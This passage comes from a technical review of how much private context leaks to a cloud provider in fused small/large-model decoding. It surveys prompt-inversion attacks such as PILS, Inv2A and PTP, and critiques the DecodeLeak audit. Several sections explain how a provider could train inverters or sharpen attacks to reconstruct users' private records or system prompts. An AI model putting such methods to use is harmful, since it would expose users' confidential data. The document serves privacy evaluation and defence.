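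PILS did much worse on system prompts. Nazir and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat "Who are you?" under system prompts from two public collections, and the inverter reached token F1 scores of 38.3 and 34.1, compared with 88.9 on held-out instructions. They attribute the drop to training that discourages models from revealing system prompts. The inverter had also been trained on a different kind of text, which seems to have contributed. Fine-tuning it on 50 system prompts from each collection raised the scores to 50.7 and 43.7. An attacker who knows what kind of document to expect could presumably improve an inverter in the same way with a few examples.

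### Moving an inverter to another model

Training an inverter for every target model is tedious, so several teams have tested whether an inverter trained on one model works on others. Morris and colleagues applied their Llama 2 7B inverters to the 13B and 70B versions. On held-out instructions, token F1 fell from 77.7 to 54.9 and 53.0 for the base models, and from 75.8 to 43.6 and 43.1 for the chat models. The scores dropped by 29% to 43% even though the models differed only in size within one family, but Morris and colleagues describe the inverters as transferring reasonably well.

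Nazir and colleagues found a way to transfer an inverter to a model family with a different vocabulary. They find the hidden state of the original model that best reproduces the new model's log-probabilities on the tokens the two vocabularies share, then give the inverter the output that this state would have produced. The method works, but not very well. On Mistral 7B Instruct, a PILS inverter trained on Llama 2 Chat reached a token F1 of 37.7 on held-out instructions, while output2prompt reached 61.0 from text alone. On the 13B version of Llama 2, PILS scored higher than logit2text on instructions and code but lower on the Anthropic prompts.

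The authors suspect that PILS learns quirks in its target model's probabilities that help only with that target. An inverter that sees only text has to rely on more general clues.

### Inverters that need only text

Edge-side fusion hides the small model's probabilities from the cloud provider, so a provider trying to recover the prompt has to work from the answer. As a baseline, Morris and colleagues trained T5 to recover prompts using only the text of answers sampled from Llama 2 Chat. It recovered no prompts exactly, but it recovered most of their words, with a token F1 of 65.1, ten points below the inverter that used probabilities.

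Output2prompt, by Collin Zhang, Morris and Vitaly Shmatikov, improved on this by combining many answers to the same hidden prompt. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (Li and Klabjan, 2024) reports that it needs 64 answers. Li and Klabjan's method needs five and no training, because it has a language model propose prompts that would explain the answers. In ordinary fused decoding, the cloud gets one answer to each query. A user who keeps asking about the same document would supply more answers, but to different questions, and none of these inverters was built for that.

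Two newer methods can work from a single answer. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a model able to turn prompts into answers already contains much of what is needed to turn answers back into prompts. Its inverter, Inv2A, uses a T5 encoder to read the answer and a linear layer to map the result into the target model's input space. The target model, with its weights frozen, then writes out the prompt. Training first pushes the encoder to give similar representations to different answers from the same prompt, then teaches it to recover the prompts. The method requires the target's weights, which the cloud can download if the target is a publicly released small model.

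On eight collections of instructions to Llama 2 Chat, Inv2A recovered 10.4% of prompts exactly and had a token F1 of 65.9, compared with 4.0% and 60.2 for output2prompt. It reached comparable performance with 20 to 30% of the training data. On synthetic system prompts, with eight answers to each, it recovered only 0.4% exactly, but a GPT-4o grader meant to approximate human judgement gave it 94.2. The grader's score is probably more relevant to a privacy attack than the exact-match rate.

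Ye and colleagues also attached Inv2A's trained encoder to other models without retraining it, and it still recovered the substance of prompts fairly well. Token F1 was 64.5 on Llama 2 13B, 55.4 on Llama 3 8B and 54.4 on Qwen2 7B, although exact recovery dropped to 6.8%, 1.7% and 0.9%. They also point out that no inverter can determine from the answer "2" whether the user asked "3−1" or "1+1". An edge-side system reveals very little about the prompt if it returns only the letter of a multiple-choice option, but much more if it explains its choice.

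### Reading answers backwards

*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, July 2026), short for "previous-token prediction", trains a new model from random weights instead of using T5. The target model continues from every token in its vocabulary for up to 256 tokens, and the researchers reverse the resulting sequences. The new model learns to continue the reversed text, and so to predict what came before. It is then fine-tuned briefly on 400 real prompts and their answers. To invert an answer, the attacker reverses it, lets the new model continue, and reverses the continuation to get a prompt. The method needs one answer and no access to the target's weights or probabilities.

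On 100 prompts to Qwen3-0.6B, Suhail and colleagues report an "exact" score of 64.8% and a token F1 of 63.6%. The "exact" score can't be the share of prompts recovered in full, because each of those prompts would have an F1 of 100% and the average F1 would then be at least 64.8%. The score therefore can't be compared with the exact-recovery figures for PILS or Inv2A.

The comparison with output2prompt also depends on the measure. PTP beat the best version of output2prompt on BLEU, 63.1 to 40.6, but trailed on similarity of meaning and on ROUGE-L, 67.0 to 69.9. ROUGE-L rewards matching words in the right order, even with gaps between them. PTP's results do show that an attacker with only a few hundred real prompts can substantially reconstruct prompts from single answers. When Suhail and colleagues applied the inverter to answers from GPT-4o, token-level accuracy fell sharply, but the recovered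 prompts stayed close in meaning to the originals.

### Training compared with search

Skapars and colleagues compared SODA, their search method, with trained inverters on the small TinyStories-33M model, using prompts of one to ten random tokens. Given all the logits for one output token, SODA recovered 79.5% of the prompts exactly, the next-best search method 19.7%, and a trained T5 inverter 3.9%. Given 25 tokens of output text and no logits, SODA recovered 3.6% and a trained inverter 0.5%.

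Random strings are the worst case for a trained inverter because they contain no language patterns for it to learn. On natural text, a text-only inverter trained on children's stories recovered 29.4% of prompts from other such stories, and one trained on Reddit comments recovered 14.5% of new comments. When the researchers swapped the two test sets, the figures dropped to 9.9% and 8.9%. An inverter's success therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker has trained it on text similar to the target prompts.

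The same team tried to recover 5,000 synthetic texts of 15 to 24 tokens containing details such as names, passwords and identity numbers. No method recovered any text exactly. SODA placed 139 tokens of personal information correctly, less than 1% of the total, and the trained inverter placed 4. That inverter was trained only on random strings, so the test is little evidence of how one trained on similar texts would perform.

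Search also has practical drawbacks. SODA requires the prompt's length as an input, and a full run on Qwen2.5-3B took almost 25 minutes per prompt. But since search can confirm a correct guess, a provider could use an inverter to draft the private context and then use search to correct individual words. The failed correction rounds in the 2023 work suggest this may be difficult.

### What carries over to fused decoding

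No one appears to have published a test of a trained inverter on fused decoding. In their 2026 audit, Zhang and colleagues prompted the cloud's own model to guess the private context. They acknowledge that they trained no inverter and that stronger attacks might change the results. For now, the risk has to be estimated from single-model experiments.

A provider could easily get training data. It could collect public texts that resemble the private ones, such as published case reports, and write questions about them. It could then run both models through the whole protocol and record exactly what the cloud would receive. In every real case, it would also know the public query and could give it to the inverter as an additional input. The inverter wouldn't need to transfer between models, because the provider could train it on the same model that runs on the user's device, unless someone had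 privately fine-tuned that model, as in CoGenesis. The losses in the transfer tests suggest that private fine-tuning would protect prompts somewhat, but a fine-tuned copy is probably closer to its original than a 13B model is to a 7B one.

If the device uploads full distributions, PILS should work with few changes. It needs the log-probabilities of the same few thousand tokens at every step, but a top-100 upload includes only 100 tokens, and these change from step to step. An inverter for such uploads would have to take pairs of tokens and probabilities as input. Morris and colleagues suggested a similar design as future work, so that the inverter could match each probability to its word.

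The private text is the larger obstacle. Prompts in LaMini, which supplies most of the instructions in the 2023 training set, average about 21 words. The private passages in the audit average 47.5 words for medical questions and 60.6 for everyday ones, so many are near or above the early inverters' 64-token limit. Real medical records are far longer. An attacker can raise the limit, but Ye and colleagues found that BLEU scores generally fell as prompts grew, and a record contains many more unpredictable details than "Write a Python script to find the average". A realistic inverter would probably recover the conditions and symptoms that affect the answer but miss most dates, doses and incidental facts.

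It is hard to tell how much the audit gained or lost by prompting a model instead of training one. Morris and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 100 likeliest tokens from Llama 2 Chat and a few worked examples, and it reached a token F1 of 25.4, against 75.8 for their trained inverter. But the inverter had the full distribution, and in a smaller test its score fell sharply when it had only the top 100. The gap was much narrower with text as the input. In tests by Ye and colleagues, GPT-4o with four examples reached 51.7, compared with 60.2 for output2prompt and 65.9 for Inv2A. Training would therefore probably improve on the audit's attack moderately for short lists of tokens, and possibly a great deal for a provider that receives whole distributions.

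## An audit of fused decoding on medical and everyday questions

DecodeLeak, a 2026 audit by Zhang, Zou and colleagues, runs fused decoding on 2,000 questions, records the tokens that the cloud could see at each step, and prompts the cloud's own model to write out the private passage. It gives the most direct measurements so far of how much an ordinary answer exposes. However, its tables don't show how well guessing alone would have done, so the main figures are hard to interpret.

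### Questions with a hidden passage

The team built two benchmarks of 1,000 questions each. MedPriv comes from MedQA-USMLE, a public collection of questions from the US medical licensing exam. CommPriv comes from Cosmos QA, which tests commonsense understanding of short everyday stories. Each item has a passage, which became the private context, and a question with four answer options, which became the public query.

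One MedPriv question asks which drug a doctor should add to a man's regimen to improve his overall survival. The private passage describes a 70-year-old with severe heart failure, and the correct answer is spironolactone. One CommPriv question asks how a reader would describe the narrator of a story. In the private passage, the narrator takes someone, apparently a pet, outside every fifteen minutes "just to be safe", and the correct answer is that the narrator is cautious.

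OpenAI's GPT-5.4 screened the source questions. The researchers instructed it to keep a question only if the passage contained decisive information that the public query lacked, and to reject questions that could be answered from general knowledge or the wording of the options. It then proposed the private evidence, meaning the shortest phrases in the passage that point to the right answer and don't appear in the public query. The researchers checked both steps by hand, removing questions whose passages weren't decisive, deleting filler and shortening phrases that were too broad.

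| Average per item | MedPriv | CommPriv |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the public question | 16.1 | 9.3 |
| Words in the private passage | 47.5 | 60.6 |
| Words of private evidence | 26.5 | 30.6 |
| Evidence phrases | 13.7 | 7.5 |

The evidence makes up about half of each passage, so it includes many ordinary words as well as revealing ones. For the heart-failure patient, it includes "visits", "office" and "treatment", which reveal almost nothing about him. The question also looks like one that GPT-5.4 should have rejected, since the screening instructions told it to reject questions that mostly test treatment guidelines.

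### How the models answered

The team tested Qwen2.5-72B paired with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Llama-3.1-70B paired with Llama-3.2-3B. The main results come from the Qwen pair. Every run used a fusion weight of 0.3, and the system always chose the most probable fused token and limited answers to 256 tokens.

On both benchmarks, the Qwen pair was about 15 points more accurate than the better model alone. The gains would probably be smaller on questions in general, because the instructions for screening medical questions were to select those that a small model with the passage should answer better than a large model without it.

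The models named an option and explained it, which the 256-token limit allowed. Explaining a medical choice usually means restating the symptoms behind it.

The CommPriv accuracies are evidence of a leak. The large model alone picks the right option 35.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Fused decoding gives the cloud an answer that is right 70.8% of the time, so the cloud gains information about the passage that it couldn't get from the question. The user accepts this leak by asking a shared system for a correct answer. The audit's other measurements concern what else leaks to the cloud.

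### Counting the exposed evidence

DecodeLeak takes the K most probable tokens from one model's next-token distribution at each step and pools them over the whole answer. Token recall is the share of tokens in the private evidence that appear in this pool. Word recall and span recall are the equivalent shares for whole words and whole phrases.

In the hospital example, the private evidence about the overdose patient might be "slow breathing", "pinpoint pupils" and "methadone". A tokeniser might split these five words into seven tokens: slow, breathing, pin, point, pupils, meth and adone. With K = 3 and a three-token answer, the sets might be as follows.

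| Step | Three most probable tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | naloxone, slow, point |
| 2 | because, pupils, meth |
| 3 | breathing, the, pupils |

The pool has eight different tokens. Five of the seven evidence tokens are among them, so token recall is 71%. Only "slow", "breathing" and "pupils" are there as complete words, so word recall is three out of five, or 60%. "Slow breathing" is the only complete phrase, so span recall is 33%; the phrase counts even though its two words come from different steps. The pool doesn't distinguish evidence such as "breathing" from filler such as "because", so high recall doesn't mean that an attacker could pick out the right tokens.

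The paper's word measure, based on a text-overlap score called ROUGE-1, can't work exactly like this. In one run with a strong defence, the word measure fell to 0.02% while span recall stayed at 4.7%. If a whole phrase is in the pool, so are its words, so the two measures must match text differently. Token recall is safer to rely on.

### What goes into the pool

With cloud-side fusion, the device uploads the small model's top-K tokens, and DecodeLeak pools them. With edge-side fusion, the device doesn't upload these tokens, so DecodeLeak pools the large model's top-K tokens. These can still include private evidence because the small model has influenced the answer so far.

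A cloud that does the fusing also has the large model's predictions, but DecodeLeak leaves them out of the cloud-side count. Since the two modes produce essentially the same answer, such a cloud could combine both pools. Its token recall would be at least as high as the paper's cloud-side figure.

### Asking the large model for the passage

In DecodeLeak's other test, the cloud's large model tries to reconstruct the passage from the public query and the token sets from every step. It writes its best estimate of the private context as ordinary text, with one attempt per passage and no training for the task.

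The paper scores the result by ROUGE-1 recall, the share of words in the true passage that also appear in the reconstruction. ROUGE-1 F1 balances recall against the share of the reconstruction's words that are in the true passage. To limit the cost, the team ran this test on a fixed set of 200 MedPriv items.

These are the Qwen results on MedPriv without any defence, in percent, with K = 100.

| Measure | Cloud-side | Edge-side |
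|---|---|---|
| Token recall | 56.6 | 43.0 |
| Word recall | 48.3 | 34.6 |
| Span recall | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| Reconstruction, ROUGE-1 recall | 41.1 | 39.2 |
| Reconstruction, ROUGE-1 F1 | 32.7 | 30.3 |

On CommPriv, token recall was about 37% with edge-side fusion. With cloud-side fusion it was roughly 56%, a figure inferred from the paper's report that a defence cut recall by 87.2%, to about 7%.

Moving the fusion to the device lowers token recall on MedPriv by almost 14 points but leaves span recall unchanged. The reconstructions are only two points worse, which could be chance with 200 items. Keeping the small model's probabilities off the network therefore did little to stop this attack, probably because the rationale gives the large model much of the information it needs. The undefended results don't support the paper's claim, made in its discussion of defences, that edge-side fusion leaks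 more because every token the cloud receives depends on the private passage.

The reconstructions are also less accurate than a recall of 41% might suggest. The average recall and F1 together imply that only about 27% of the words in a cloud-side reconstruction were in the true passage, and that the reconstructions were about one and a half times as long as the originals. Longer guesses tend to raise recall because each extra word is another chance of a match.

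### How much would guessing score?

The paper calls its 100-token cutoff compact, which is true of a single step, where 100 tokens are less than 0.1% of either model family's vocabulary. Over 256 steps, though, the pool could hold up to 25,600 different tokens, or about 17% of the Qwen vocabulary. Real pools are smaller because the sets overlap and many answers presumably end early.

A random 17% of the vocabulary would contain about 17% of the evidence tokens on average, but the top 100 tokens at each step are mostly common words and words that fit the topic, and much of the private evidence consists of the same kinds of words. "Year", "old" and "male" would probably appear in the pool for almost any question about a male patient, whatever his record contained.

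ROUGE-1 has a similar problem, because matching "of" counts as much as matching a diagnosis. The heart-failure passage has 22 words if "70-year-old" counts as three. An attacker who sees only the question might write: "A 65-year-old man comes to the office for treatment of high blood pressure." The age and disease are wrong, but "a", "year", "old", "office", "for", "treatment" and "of" all match, giving a recall of 32%. Changing the disease to heart failure, which a doctor might guess from seeing spironolactone among the options, raises recall to 41%, the audit's average for cloud-side fusion. One invented guess about one short passage is weak evidence about the average item, but it shows that a score of 41% can arise without any leak.

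The audit needed a control with the private passage removed, but none of the paper's tables reports one. In this control, the small model would see only the public query, and the large model would try to reconstruct the passage from the resulting token sets. Subtracting the control's scores from the published ones would show how much the private context had contributed. The team also tested DP-Fusion, a defence that pulls the small model's distribution towards a public baseline. Its strictest setting should come close to removing the passage's influence, but no table gives a score for that setting either.

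The results for CoVeil, the same paper's proposed defence, offer a rough substitute. In edge-side fusion, CoVeil steers the device away from tokens that the small model favours more strongly than the large one does. At its strongest reported setting, accuracy on MedPriv fell to 20.2%, below chance, so the answers can't have conveyed much useful evidence. Token recall was still 25.6%, down from 43.0% without the defence. On CommPriv, recall fell from about 37% to 26.6%.

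This suggests that more than half of the edge-side figure may come from wording that the large model would have predicted anyway. The comparison is imperfect. The answers at that setting were very odd, with the device's chosen token ranking about 48th on average in the fused distribution, so the large model's predictions may differ from those it would make after a normal answer to the public query. The device also still used the private passage to decide which tokens to avoid. Even so, a baseline of around 25% seems more realistic than zero.

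### Exam questions the model may already know

Because MedPriv consists of public exam questions, the large model may have seen some of the private passages in training. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports an experiment close to the missing control, in which twelve models were given only the answer options from 2,576 medical questions and asked to reconstruct the hidden question. Almost half of the questions came from MedQA-USMLE, the source of MedPriv, and their hidden text includes the patient description.

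A separate model judged whether each reconstruction matched the original question. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, succeeded on 26.8% of questions and the weakest on 9.3%. The judge appears to have been reliable, since it accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases of real questions and rejected all 156 deliberate mismatches.

Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that a match could come from memory or from inference, since a distinctive set of options can suggest the case behind it. Either explanation is a problem for DecodeLeak, because neither requires a leak from the user's device. The figures don't translate directly into ROUGE-1, and most of the models are newer than Qwen2.5-72B. But the cloud in DecodeLeak had more information, since it received the question as well as the options. Even reconstructions that fail the judge's test would share many words with the original.

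There are other reasons to suspect memorisation. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen2.5 models do remarkably well on MATH-500, a public mathematics test, even when they see only part of each question. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) checked whether models could reproduce a withheld part of each test question. Several open models scored high, including Llama-3.3-70B, a close relative of the large Llama model in the audit. Some reproduced questions from two broad exam collections with more than 95% of the characters correct. Neither result concerns MedQA-USMLE, so they show only that memorisation is a real risk for these model families.

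If memorisation contributed to the reconstructions, the audit overstates what the same attack would recover from real records, because a cloud provider's model can't have memorised a medical record that has never left the user's phone. Informed guessing, however, also works on real patients. That is a privacy problem, but fused decoding doesn't cause it.

Other privacy research shows how much a control can change the conclusion. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) examines attacks that use a trained model to infer a hidden fact about people in its training data. Two of these attacks correctly inferred a patient's ethnicity in Texas hospital data 58% and 60% of the time, while always guessing the most common ethnicity was right 72% of the time. Someone who knew the general statistics could do as well or better without the model, even though the attacks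 had seemed to extract private information.

Jayaraman and Evans also found an attack that passed the test. It inspects the model's internal workings, and about half of the 100 patients it picked as most likely to be Hispanic were Hispanic, compared with 24% for a guesser with the same 50 sample records. A similar control for DecodeLeak could confirm that much of the measured exposure is real. The mathematics of fused decoding gives good reason to expect a real leak, but its size is still unknown.

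Such a control is easy to run with fused decoding. In their own audit, Yuan and colleagues hid random six-digit codes in documents and included a control in which the cloud received only the public query. As expected, the cloud never produced a code in that control, because a random number can't be guessed from the question. Symptoms are much easier to guess, so the comparison was more important for DecodeLeak.

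### What a better attacker could do

The audit may also understate the danger. Its attacker ignores the probabilities that the cloud receives in cloud-side fusion, which show how strongly the small model favours each token. A token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in fifty is much more informative than "the", but the attacker treats both as equal entries in the list.

The attacker also doesn't use a copy of the small model, which would show what that model predicts without the private passage. Removing those predicted tokens from the device's upload would leave a much shorter list in which words from the passage stood out. Unfortunately, the audit didn't include this calculation, which would also have supplied most of the missing control.

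Training would probably help as well. Morris and colleagues' trained inverter did far better than a prompted GPT-4, although it also saw more of the output. Even GPT-4 had worked examples to learn from, which DecodeLeak's attacker lacked, and the audit team didn't systematically improve the attacker's prompt. Longer answers can also help an inverter. Nazir and colleagues trained one on 16 steps of output, and its prompt recovery rose by 5 to 27 points when they gave it 32 steps at test time. Many answers in the audit could be several times longer than 32 steps.

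Finally, the attacker was a model from 2024. A provider could answer the user with one model and later study the records with a much stronger one, which would presumably make better use of faint clues. The stronger model would also be better at guessing a plausible patient from the question alone, so an audit would still need a control to tell how much of its score came from the leak.

### Why high recall and failed reconstruction can both be true

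The audit's 56.6% and the result reported for CoGenesis, the early fused-decoding system, measure different things, so both can be correct even though they seem to conflict. In the CoGenesis paper, Zhang and colleagues considered the system secure partly because attacks rarely reconstructed a prompt exactly.

Exact reconstruction requires every word in the right order, while token recall measures how many pieces of evidence appear anywhere in a pool that may contain thousands of tokens. Suppose a text has 26 words and each has an independent 57% chance of being in the pool. The expected recall is 57%, but all 26 words would be there only about once in two million cases, and the attacker would still have to find them and put them in order. Real words aren't independent, so the true odds would differ, but recall can be high even when there are almost no exact matches. For example, the text-only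 inverter that Morris and colleagues trained recovered most of the words but no prompt exactly.

The low rate of exact recovery therefore gives a patient little reassurance, but 56.6% token recall doesn't show that the provider has learned the diagnosis. The provider's pool could include "year", "old", "office" and "treatment" but nothing about the patient's heart. A more useful test would measure how often the attacker can name the diagnosis or the drug with the transcript and without it.

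## How the leak changes with decoding settings

The audit's 56.6% comes from a single configuration: the 100 most likely tokens at each step, greedy decoding, answers of up to 256 tokens, a fusion weight of 0.3 and the Qwen pair of models. The designer of a real system could change any of these, but researchers have varied only a few of them in fused decoding. Some of the evidence therefore comes from single models and may not apply to fused decoding.

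### Tokens shared per step

Zhang and colleagues plotted evidence recall in fused decoding on 200 questions for cutoffs K up to 100. Recall rose with K in both modes and on both benchmarks. On the medical questions, recall with cloud-side fusion was 56.6% at K = 100 and averaged 46.7% over all cutoffs from 1 to 100. With edge-side fusion, the figures were 43.0% and 35.0%.

The average is so close to the final value that much of the exposure must come at small K. If recall had climbed in a straight line from zero, the cloud-side average would have been about 28%. Since recall can't fall as K grows, the two published numbers also imply that it had reached at least 37% by K = 50. They aren't enough to determine recall at K = 10, but it would be about 33% if each doubling of K added the same amount. Uploading ten tokens per step, as in CoGenesis, might therefore expose more than half as much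 evidence as uploading 100.

Some of the rise in recall as K grows is not due to a leak, because recall must reach 100% once K covers the whole vocabulary. Evidence found at small K is harder to attribute to chance, since 256 steps at K = 10 can expose at most 2,560 different tokens, less than 2% of the Qwen vocabulary. The audit's missing control still matters at every K.

Limiting K, the number of tokens whose probabilities are uploaded, protects the user only in cloud-side fusion, where the device chooses K. In edge-side fusion, the cloud computes the large model's distribution itself, so it has access to every token's probability regardless of K.

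Designers of edge-side systems can choose how many of the large model's probabilities to send to the device. Yuan and colleagues tested this with their own fusion rule on 300 maths problems whose numbers they hid from the cloud. They track leakage with a charge, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), that adds up how far the private context shifts each token choice from what public information alone would give. The charge is an upper limit on what the answers can reveal on average, but doesn't measure what an attacker recovers. Sending probabilities for 8 tokens instead of 64 raised the average charge from 71 to 87 nats, while sending 256 instead of 64 made no difference. Sending the device less may therefore make the leak slightly worse, although they ran this comparison only once.

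### Why an inverter needs nearly the whole distribution

An experiment with a single model seems to contradict the audit. Morris and colleagues trained inverters on prompts of up to 16 tokens and gave each inverter only the k highest probabilities from a single step.

| Probabilities kept | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 21.4 | 39.2 |
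| 10,000 | 30.7 | 52.0 |
| 32,000 (all) | 38.5 | 60.1 |

Using only the top 1,000 tokens cut BLEU by almost half, even though they held 98% of the probability on average. The inverter's scores were identical with one token and with ten, which suggests that the extra nine didn't help and that guessing a typical prompt is enough to reach an F1 of about 17. Using the top 100 raised F1 by only four points.

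In another test, the team kept only the most likely tokens, the least likely tokens or a random selection, and blanked out the rest of the distribution. The most likely tokens helped most, but reconstruction stayed poor until the inverter had almost the whole distribution.

Sharing the top 100 tokens looks nearly harmless in one experiment but exposes more than half of the private evidence in the other, mainly because the inverter had to rebuild a whole prompt from one step, while the audit counts evidence tokens that appear anywhere in the lists from an entire answer. If a symptom has a 1% chance of being in the top 100 at any given step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

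Short lists can leak the prompt even when a trained inverter fails to recover it. The search method SODA recovered most prompts of one to three tokens from the top 100 logits at one step. Training an inverter on the top-100 lists from whole answers would be a better test of short lists.

### Length of the answer

PILS, the inverter that reads several steps of a single model's output, provides the clearest evidence on how answer length affects the leak. The table shows the percentage of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that Nazir and colleagues recovered exactly.

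| Steps in training / testing | Instructions | Code requests | Anthropic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 16 / 16 | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| 16 / 32 | 45.4 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
| 32 / 32 | 47.0 | 59.6 | 11.9 |
| 32 / 64 | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

On instructions, the first 15 extra steps add 16 points and the next 48 add fewer than 11. On code requests, by contrast, an inverter trained on 16 steps gains 33 points when it gets 32 at test time, although the paper's summary gives 27 points as the largest gain of this kind. The benefit eventually levels off, and an inverter trained on one step gains nothing from more steps. An attacker who expects long answers would therefore do better to train on long ones.

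Early tokens may reveal more than later ones. In *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*, Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2024) measured how much a private text changes the log-probability of each token a single model writes. They call this change context influence and add it up over the response. With OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, influence was highest for the first 10 tokens. They suggest this is because the model relies more on its own text as the response grows. The total still increases with every token that the context affects.

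Figures from Yuan and colleagues are consistent with longer answers leaking more in fused decoding. Their step-by-step maths solutions, of about 290 tokens, had an average charge of 71 nats, while short answers to questions about private documents averaged between 12 and 23 nats. However, the tasks differ in more than length, since every maths solution has to use the hidden numbers.

### Calling the cloud only for the opening

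If exposure grows with each shared step, the device could limit it by using the cloud model only for the start of the answer and finishing alone. Zhang and colleagues tried this in the CoGenesis paper with Qwen models of 72 billion and 1.8 billion parameters. The table gives GPT-4-turbo's scores.

| Tokens written with the cloud | Overall score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.44 |
| 8 | 7.72 |
| 16 | 7.78 |
| 32 | 7.94 |
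| 64 | 7.94 |
| 128 | 7.98 |
| Whole response | 8.12 |

Collaborating for eight tokens gave about 40% of the full benefit, and 32 tokens gave about three quarters. The individual differences are small and reported without error bars, but the pattern is promising. A device that uploaded 10 logits per step for 32 tokens would send 320 token-score pairs instead of more than 5,000.

The team measured only quality, so the privacy gain is unknown. If the result from Flemings and colleagues carries over, the opening tokens depend most on the private context, so the leak would shrink less than the number of shared tokens does. But the cloud would never receive the rest of the text, which might contain most of the names and dates.

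### Temperature and sampling

Temperature, T, controls how random the choice of token is. The software divides every logit by T before applying softmax, so values below 1 favour the most likely tokens more strongly, and values near 0 amount to greedy decoding. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

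The fused-decoding audit used greedy decoding, and Yuan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7. Neither team tested other temperatures, so the evidence on decoding settings comes from single models. Morris and colleagues altered the probabilities from Llama 2 7B before passing them to their inverter, which performed best at a temperature of 1 and worse at higher or lower temperatures. With top-k and top-p, the inverter needed almost the whole distribution.

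A cloud that knows the temperature T can undo its effect on uploaded probabilities, so changing T offers little defence. At T = 0.5, the small model's probabilities in the hospital example change from (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) to about (0.91, 0.02, 0.07). Taking the square root of each and rescaling them to sum to one restores the originals. Temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens, so an attacker who uses only the identities of the top K tokens loses nothing. Morris and colleagues' inverter probably struggled because it had been trained on unaltered probabilities. Extreme temperatures can destroy information through rounding, but moderate ones shouldn't.

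In edge-side fusion, temperature changes how much a single token reveals. Suppose that without the patient's record the small model would agree with the large one, so the fused probability of "naloxone" would be 0.20 instead of 0.55. At T = 1, the record makes that token 2.75 times as likely. At T = 0.5, the probabilities are about 0.11 and 0.75, so the record makes it about 7 times as likely. With greedy decoding, the device writes "naloxone" only if the record is there, so the token fully reveals the record's influence. Greedy decoding has an advantage where the record doesn't change the top token, because the cloud then sees the same token it would have seen without the record.

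*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) predicts the opposite effect for attacks on single models, including attempts to extract system prompts. It lowers the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 and top-p from 0.95 to 0.5, because less varied outputs should leak less. That makes sense for an attacker who can repeat a query many times and compare the answers. But an honest cloud in fused decoding gets one answer per query, so the single-token reasoning seems more relevant. Morris and colleagues advise returning only text and setting the temperature to 0, which they call the "only foolproof" protection. That may not protect the prompt here, because the cloud still gets one answer, and later inverters recovered much of a prompt from the text of one answer.

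### The fusion weight

The fusion weight α affects the two modes very differently. In cloud-side fusion, the device uploads the small model's distribution, which depends on the public query, the private context and the answer so far, but not directly on α. The first upload is therefore the same for every α, and later uploads differ only if changing α has changed the answer so far.

In the hospital example, the cloud receives (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) whatever the value of the weight α. Raising α to 0.8 would change the fused answer to "glucose", making the system less useful while exposing the same probabilities. Even at α = 1, when the large model alone determines the output, a device that followed the protocol would keep uploading probabilities computed from the private record.

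With edge-side fusion, α controls how far the chosen token can reflect the private context. At α = 1 it can't reflect it at all, and nothing leaks. For smaller values, suppose the large model prefers token a to token b by a margin m. With greedy decoding, the small model can reverse that preference only if

(1 − α) · [p_S(b) − p_S(a)] > α · m

The difference in square brackets is at most 1, so a reversal is impossible when the margin m is greater than (1 − α)/α. At α = 0.8, that limit is 0.25, so the private context can't reverse any larger margin. At α = 0.5 or below, the limit is at least 1, and m can't exceed 1. At the audit's value of 0.3, the small model can therefore override the large one at any step.

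A higher weight α makes reversals rarer, but each one reveals more. At α = 0.3, the word "naloxone" implies that the small model scored it at least 0.13 higher than "glucose". At α = 0.6, "naloxone" is still chosen, and the implied gap is at least 0.45.

With sampling at T = 1, changing the private context can shift the probability of any token by at most 1 − α at each step. At α = 0.9 the limit is 10 percentage points, but a 200-token answer can leak information about the context at each of its 200 steps.

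No study has tested any of this directly. The audit kept α at 0.3, and Zhang and colleagues published no curve of leakage against α. The closest measurements come from Yuan and colleagues, who ran a weighted average of a 0.5-billion-parameter small model and a 7-billion-parameter large one on questions about private documents. Limiting the small model's share to three quarters, equivalent to α = 0.25, lowered the leakage charge by 25 to 34% compared with giving it full weight, in one case from 27.0 to 17.9 nats. Answer quality rose slightly in three of the four comparisons, so a little influence from the large model seems to help both privacy and accuracy.

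They also varied an "evidence weight" in their own fusion rule. This weight multiplies the change that the private context makes to the small model's log-probabilities, much as in *CoSteer*. These are the results on the maths problems.

| Evidence weight | Average charge (nats) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 7 |
| 1 | 57 | 66 |
| 2 | 71 | 75 |
| 3 | 108 | 67 |
| 4 | 153 | 62 |

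Increasing the weight up to 2 improves the user's answers but also enlarges the leak. Beyond 2, the leak keeps growing while accuracy falls.

Flemings and colleagues found a similar pattern in single models by mixing the logits a model produces with and without a private text. When Llama 3 8B summarised news articles, switching from the with-context logits alone to an equal mix cut context influence from 64.6 to 16.0. The number of responses that took at least half their tokens directly from the article fell from 285 in 1,000 to 8, but the summaries got much worse, with ROUGE-L falling from 17.4 to 10.3. On questions about medical abstracts, the same change removed all 58 such responses and lowered ROUGE-L only from 19.2 to 17.7. How much quality drops when the context's influence is reduced seems to depend heavily on how much the task needs the context.

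### The model pair

The audit's second pair, Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.2-3B, leaked more than the Qwen pair on every recall measure for the medical questions. The figures are percentages at K = 100, except for the average.

| Measure | Qwen, cloud-side | Llama, cloud-side | Qwen, edge-side | Llama, edge-side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token recall | 56.6 | 68.5 | 43.0 | 58.8 |
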